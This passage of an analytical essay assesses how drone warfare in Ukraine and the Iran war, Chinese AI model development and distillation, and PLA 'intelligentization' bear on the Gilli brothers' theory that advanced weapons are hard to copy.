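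Part of the 2016 argument has held up. Iran had four decades of practice, since the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) traces its drone industry back to the Mohajer-1, a surveillance drone from 1985. Large drones have also spread less than small ones. Michael Kreuzer checked his own 2014 forecasts against ten years of wars and concluded in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* that tactical drones had spread widely and "strategic" ones had not. But the brothers' forecast was wrong about loitering munitions, which were among their own cases in 2016. Russia has since built tens of thousands of one-way attack drones based on Iranian designs.

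AI guidance is spreading too, in a modest form. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that Russia and Ukraine were racing to develop drones with machine vision and that both were having trouble. A year later, Scharre reported that many Ukrainian drones could fly the last few hundred metres to a target on their own. The pilot picks the target on the screen, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, the software keeps steering towards it, for 12 seconds if the drone is 300 metres away and flying at 90 kilometres an hour.

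Tracking a target that a person has already chosen is much easier for software than finding a hidden tank among thousands of objects, and it avoids most of the data and false-alarm problems that make target recognition hard. Longer-range systems also use simple methods. Ukrainian strike drones that fly up to 600 miles navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian drone experts have claimed the autopilot of Russia's Tyuvik drone similarly combines stored maps with image recognition. Scharre expects drones that search wide areas and choose targets themselves, but he wrote that most drones in 2026 were still remotely piloted or used simple automation.

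### Inflicting serious costs

According to Scharre, drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did. Ukraine also used anti-ship missiles and drone boats that cost about $300,000 each to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. These results are hard to reconcile with excluding small drones on the grounds that their effects are only tactical. Millions of FPV drones a year have changed how both armies fight, even though each one has only a tactical effect.

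Countermeasures matter a great deal, but they have not stopped the drones. CNAS (2024) found that electronic warfare, mainly jamming, was the most effective defence, and that both armies also hung wire nets, hunted drone operators and sent drones to attack other drones. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded that the war in Ukraine had disproved two myths: that superior drones would decide it, and that air defences and jamming would quickly neutralize them. The Gillis and their co-authors had predicted something like the second, but only for large drones, and their prediction came true for the TB2.

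The human part of their argument has held up well. Matlack and Gill (2026), writing for a think tank at the London School of Economics, reported that Ukrainian military experts attribute 80% of a mission's success to the pilot, though this is a rough opinion rather than a measurement. Still, Ukraine has been sending people as well as equipment to the Middle East. Mondo Internazionale's *Ukraine is exporting the war of drones* described specialized units with four years' experience of shooting down Shaheds. Tacit knowledge clearly matters in drone warfare, but in this case richer countries need it from a weaker one.

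In an interview with The Jerusalem Post on 30 March 2026, Mauro Gilli said Iran had destroyed radars worth about a billion dollars, and concluded that their owners had not thought enough about how to defend them. He said Western countries, Israel and the Gulf states had "way more advanced technologies", but that how a military uses its technology also matters. He attributed Iran's successes more to its ingenuity and organization than to its weapons. He doubted that Iran could have found the E-3 by itself, because such aircraft keep moving, and thought Russia was helping with targeting.

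This is consistent with his earlier work, since Iran apparently needed a larger power's sensors to hit the E-3. But it is also a large concession, because if a better-organized opponent with inferior weapons can destroy billion-dollar radars, superior technology protects its owner less than the 2016 articles implied.

The losses in the Gulf are weaker evidence about drones than Scharre's essay suggests. He says missiles destroyed the E-3 and struck five tanker aircraft. Iran's drones probably helped by using up interceptors and the defenders' attention, but neither cheap quadcopters nor AI hit those aircraft. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hybrid clashes* cites a US Department of Defense analysis that found Shaheds made up 66% of Iranian responses up to 9 March but did not compromise American combat capability. The Pentagon has reason to play down the damage, and the analysis covers only the first ten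 days.

Cheaper defences may also make defending less expensive relative to attacking. Scharre lists an American interceptor, the Merops, at about $15,000. That is less than half the usual estimate for a Shahed, though some recent estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000.

#### Guerrillas and their rifles

Gilli's most direct work on weaker forces is about small arms. In *Weapons of the weak*, Pischedda, Gilli and Gilli (2025) ask why some insurgents defeat governments and others do not. Earlier research had looked at the two sides' characteristics and strategies, or at their relative firepower. They argue that relative firepower is the wrong measure, because guerrillas avoid the battles in which a government could use its heavy weapons. In their view, success depends on how many soldiers the guerrillas can kill or wound with small arms in a hit-and-run attack.

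If a rebel's rifle becomes twice as deadly over some decades and the army's artillery becomes ten times as deadly, the rebels' relative firepower falls to a fifth of what it was. Yet the army may lose twice as many men in each ambush, because the rebels leave before the artillery can fire. Pischedda and the Gillis trace the improvement in small arms to inventions of the mid-nineteenth century. Their statistical tests on campaigns from 1800 to 2005 supported the argument, though a trend that lasts 150 years is hard to separate from others of the same period, such as the growth of nationalism.

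The article qualifies Gilli's scepticism about whether weaker forces can inflict serious damage. According to the article, technology can help them win even when they remain much weaker than their opponents. This is consistent with his argument that complex weapons are hard to copy, because a rifle needs no satellites and hardly any maintenance. An FPV drone is closer to a rifle than to a Reaper in that one person can carry it and it is cheap enough to lose. This comparison is an inference, since the article's data stop in 2005, but it suggests that Gilli's work on guerrillas may be a better guide to small drones than his work on large drones.

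### Matching a great power

Neither war has shown that drones can replace the rest of an armed force. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, noted that Iran began with only a rudimentary air force and few modern air defences. Iran could not prevent 13,000 strikes on its territory. In Ukraine, drones make it hard for either army to gather troops for an attack, which helps whoever is defending. This has helped Ukraine hold its lines, but it also helps Russia keep the land it has taken.

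Stronger countries can buy cheap drones too. War Room (2025), a journal of the US Army War College, argued that drones had brought Ukraine no decisive strategic advantage, partly because Russia built its own arsenal. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in Politico's *5 ways the Iran war shows NATO is not ready to fight Russia* (2026), said Russia was making 6,000 to 7,000 one-way attack drones a month by April 2026. He also thought European air forces could devastate the Russian army in the field if they won control of the air. Nobody has tested that against Russia's air defences, but it is a reason to keep expensive aircraft.

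The 2022 studies included a warning, made with Ukraine in mind, that drones alone would not overcome conventional inferiority. That warning has held up well. Scharre does not really disagree, since he writes that the United States is far more powerful than Iran "by every metric" but failed to achieve its aims anyway. The introduction to the July 2026 *Foreign Affairs* interview *The End of American Military Dominance?* went further and described Iran as the side that seemed to have gained the advantage.

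Drones and missiles explain only part of that outcome. Iran also lies beside a strait that carries much of the world's oil, and its government was willing to absorb heavy bombing. A weaker state without such a position might do the same damage and gain much less from it. In 2016 the Gillis wrote that drones in the hands of poor countries "certainly will not change the distribution of military power". That claim remains defensible if military power means the ability to destroy an enemy's forces or take its territory, but it is much harder to defend if military power includes the ability to inflict more damage than a stronger country will accept to win a war.

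## Chinese AI since 2025: copied models and military use

In 2019 the brothers used China's J-20 stealth fighter, which entered service twelve years after the American F-22 and was still inferior to it, to show how little a country could gain by copying. Chinese AI companies have followed the American leaders far more closely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and let anyone download it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 reached the level of the best publicly available proprietary model from 130 days earlier. Applying the 2019 argument to DeepSeek is an inference from the theory and should not be attributed to Mauro Gilli.

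### Why a model is easier to copy than an engine

A language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training, so a copy of the file performs exactly like the original. Someone who steals the weights therefore has the finished product, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to learn how to make it. The thief needs the know-how of the engineers who trained the model only to improve it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as R1 without stealing them.

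American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so most of their competitors have to imitate the models without access to the weights. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model thousands of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a Chinese team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse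 it many times.

Distillation passes on less than copying a model's file would. The weaker model learns only from the stronger model's answers to the questions it was asked, and Reuters reports that the method cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Distillation also requires a stronger model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

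### How far behind Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka found that it was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. It scored 337 on the index he uses, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The newest leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only publicly available models, and the American companies may have had equally good private models earlier.

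The gap is wider in some skills with military uses. At its release in July 2026, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. That month British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested, among other things, whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model.

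Even so, the newer Chinese models are useful for skilled work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. If they are right, the 130-day figure for R1 made China look closer in 2025 than it was in practice, and the real progress came later.

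### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They allege that the companies used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around American restrictions, and sent millions of requests. In their view distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper.

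Some of the detail about DeepSeek is hard to accept as written. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general model on which it built R1. Apart from some versions of GPT-4, all of them came out after the original R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025 as well. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the list may refer to later versions, but it does little to explain how the company made the original R1, which surprised many people in January. The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure, from the company's report on V3, covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the earlier research too.

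China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). An American official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitments.

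Sources also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. The same official said that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American developers borrow from China too. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent ones now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

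Neither account suggests that AI models are as hard to imitate as fighter jets. If the American agencies are right, Chinese companies have saved time and money by using the leaders' work, which is the advantage of backwardness that the brothers thought had disappeared from advanced weapons. If Beijing is right, Chinese companies did much of the work themselves. That would fit the brothers' view that a follower needs its own expertise, but the United States would still lead by only months.

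That lead could grow again. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they receive to make the data less useful. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation.

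### Chips as the remaining barrier

The 2019 argument fits advanced chips much better than models. Making advanced chips requires extreme precision, specialized machines and long experience. China can buy or smuggle foreign chips and take them apart, but its engineers cannot learn how to mass-produce them that way. American export controls depend on this difficulty, because they would achieve little if Chinese factories could supply equally good chips in the same numbers. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced that it would further restrict China's access to chips from companies such as Nvidia.

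Chips also limit what an army can do with a model it has copied for free. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. No single AI chip holds that much, so the army must link several expensive chips to run the model for even one user. It needs many more to serve a headquarters, and it cannot fit a model that large on a small drone.

But many military tasks do not need a model of that size. Distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run, and Reuters found that Beijing encourages its use in factories for that reason. The same approach would suit a drone or a radar station. A chip shortage therefore holds China back most in training the largest models and running them for many users, and much less in putting small models into weapons.

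### What the Chinese military has achieved

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses the term "intelligentization" for building AI into its operations and decisions. This is the third stage of its modernization plan, after acquiring modern machines and connecting them through networks. Three studies based on different public sources describe how far the PLA has got with this stage.

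*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Austin Wang and others at RAND, an American research organization, reviews more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and official media. Sam Bresnick and colleagues at Georgetown University examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from three years for *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that the official *PLA Daily* printed in 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he counted 132 that dealt with intelligentization.

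#### Evidence of progress

Bresnick and colleagues found the PLA building prototypes that steer unmanned combat vehicles, detect cyberattacks, track ships, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Many of the PLA's requests set short deadlines, which keeps each experiment fairly cheap and lets it try many at once. The government also gives subsidies and tax incentives to technology companies that adapt civilian products for military use. Civilian industry can help a great deal with software, batteries and small robots, whereas in the brothers' account it could no longer help much with fighters and submarines.

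Logistics offers the best evidence of actual use. Wang and colleagues cite reports from army, navy and air force units across China that use AI to manage warehouses and are moving towards full automation. A warehouse resembles a civilian business, with familiar goods and regular records, so Lindsay's account of orderly settings would lead one to expect AI to succeed there early.

The PLA has also reorganized. In April 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and in June 2025 it announced a university under that force to train technical officers. Footage shows its GJ-11 drone working with a piloted J-20. In January 2026 state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones that flew in formation and divided tasks among themselves. The television report is weaker evidence than the reorganization, because a controlled test may not involve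 jamming or an enemy.

Beyond such tests, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions or coordinate groups of drones, and no sign that units had done either. They may have missed some uses, because the PLA would probably keep its most useful systems secret and the researchers could read only abstracts for some journals. Procurement requests are also limited evidence, because they record what the PLA wants but not whether the product worked.

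#### Data, trust and command

All three studies identify data as a problem. Training military AI requires data that is not on the internet, such as classified pictures of weapons and the electronic signatures of enemy radars, and Bresnick and colleagues point out that the PLA has little combat experience from which to collect it. Chinese authors whom Takagi read also complain that reconnaissance produces plenty of information but no labels, and that enemy deception mixes false data with true. According to Wang and colleagues, PLA researchers are especially short of data on underwater operations and complex air combat.

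Their proposed remedies include simulated data, wider data collection during varied operations, and methods that learn from few examples. Simulation can help with physics that engineers understand well, such as how a missile turns. It is less useful for predicting how an American submarine commander will behave, because it contains only what its programmers already believe.

Officers present a second difficulty. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. According to Bresnick and colleagues, China's leaders do not trust the chain of command and may be tempted to use AI to make up for weak officers. But an officer who cannot judge a situation is also unlikely to notice when the software has misjudged it. Some Chinese authors share this worry. Wang and colleagues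 describe their warnings about "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the AI selects for them, and their proposals for standard AI courses.

Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the dangers and limits of AI very well and is betting on it anyway. He draws on one year of one newspaper, which shows what official theorists were thinking rather than what units were doing. Many of the PLA writers he covers mainly want to invent a new form of war in which American experience counts for less, rather than catch up. They like the saying that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. The 2019 article is about imitation and does not directly address that ambition, though the brothers argued later that year that complexity also makes disruption harder. The PLA's procurement requests are less original. Bresnick and colleagues found some that closely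 resemble American programmes, including Replicator and the Pentagon's project to link the sensors and weapons of all its services.

### The same tests for American forces

The United States has more combat experience than China, and Bresnick and colleagues also credit it with more computing power and technical talent. Its forces have used AI to help choose targets in a campaign against Iran, but data from that campaign would be of limited use against China. Neither country has records of a modern naval war between great powers, so an American model for finding Chinese warships under fire would also have to learn largely from exercises and simulations.

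The United States looks weaker at testing and buying new systems. Bresnick and colleagues write that American defence procurement has "long moved at a glacial pace". Congress and the Trump administration have begun to reform it with rules that make commercial purchases easier and give contractors more room to change course. The Pentagon's difficulties with Replicator suggest that much still needs fixing.

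Trust is a problem for both sides, in different forms. American rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI systems, and American officers are better prepared than Chinese officers to exercise it. But Bresnick and colleagues think commanders and operators still need much better training in what AI can and cannot do, and that the systems must become more reliable and secure before anyone can depend on them. The US government also declared Anthropic, one of its best suppliers, a supply chain risk, which effectively barred the company from government work. China's military can run Chinese open-weight models on its own computers without any such supplier.

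The essay behind these judgements about the United States urges Washington to move faster, and it examines American contracts less closely than Chinese ones. On its evidence, the United States is ahead in what comes from experience, while China may be experimenting faster. The brothers' theory explains the American advantages well but is less helpful in explaining the speed of experimentation.

### Why wide use may matter more than being first

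Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, two scholars of technology and international politics, offer a reason to pay less attention to who has the best model. In *Engines of Power* (2023), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves many activities across an economy. Using electricity as their historical case, they argue that such technologies change military power broadly and slowly, and partly indirectly, by raising the productivity of the industries that supply an armed force. They argue that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain most.

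A fighter aircraft does one job, so the country that builds the best one has an advantage as soon as enough of them are in service. Electricity, by contrast, gave armies radio and also ran the factories that made ordinary trucks and shells, and a country could benefit from both without having invented the generator. If AI works like electricity, a three-month lead in models matters little when an armed force needs ten years to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures.

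Suppose one country has a model that saves a trained user 30% of their working time, and 10% of its military staff use it well. A rival's older model saves only 20%, but half of its staff use it. The first country saves 3% of its staff time and the second saves 10%. These numbers are invented, and the example omits tasks such as cyberattack, where a small difference in model quality may decide between success and complete failure.

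China's cheap open-weight models could help it put AI to wide use. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) thinks the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to them. But it isn't clear that China is good at getting technology widely used. In separate work, Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and the PLA's concerns about its officers also cast doubt on its ability to use AI widely.

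Ding and Dafoe agree with the Gillis that a country needs a deep base of skills and industry, and that buying or stealing a device is not enough. But the Gillis argue that the country that develops a weapon first keeps its advantage because others cannot reproduce it. Ding and Dafoe argue that others may well obtain the technology, and that the advantage goes to whoever uses it most widely.

### Could AI make other weapons easier to copy?

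AI may also weaken the 2019 argument for the weapons it was originally about. If an AI model can do expert engineering and programming, a country copying a weapon could rent or download a model to supply some of the experience it lacks. This is an inference from what the models can do, and there is no public proof of it yet from any Chinese weapons programme.

The effect should come first in software, which the brothers considered one of the J-20's weaknesses. Cloutier and colleagues report that the best Chinese models can now do many of the programming tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. Engineers can test much of an aircraft's software in simulation before anyone builds a part. In 2023, some PLA writers were already suggesting, in articles that Takagi read, that language models could write control code for robots and make weapons research more efficient.

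AI models learn mostly from what people have written down, so they have little access to tacit physical know-how, such as the lost knowledge of how to make the warhead material Fogbank. An AI system could still help engineers rediscover a process by suggesting experiments and finding patterns in the results, but people would have to make the materials, test the engines and wait to see whether they failed.

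Suppose a fighter takes twenty years to develop, with twelve spent on design, software and integration, and eight on building and testing hardware. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the project would take 9.2 years, and even a hundredfold speedup would leave it at a little over eight. These figures are also invented, and in practice the two kinds of work overlap, but they show why physical testing would become the main obstacle. In this example, a copier could still save more than half the time without building or testing hardware any faster.

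The leader can use AI too, and has slightly better models. If both countries work twice as fast, a follower that used to be twelve years behind would be six, but the leader would also replace its weapons sooner, so the copy might be just as obsolete when it arrived. A follower would gain on the leader only if AI helped it more, for example by supplying skills that the leader's engineers already had. The two new combat aircraft that China has been flying since late 2024 may provide some evidence. If they enter service much faster than the J-20 did, AI may be one reason, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of the twenty-five years of experience that China's engineers now have.
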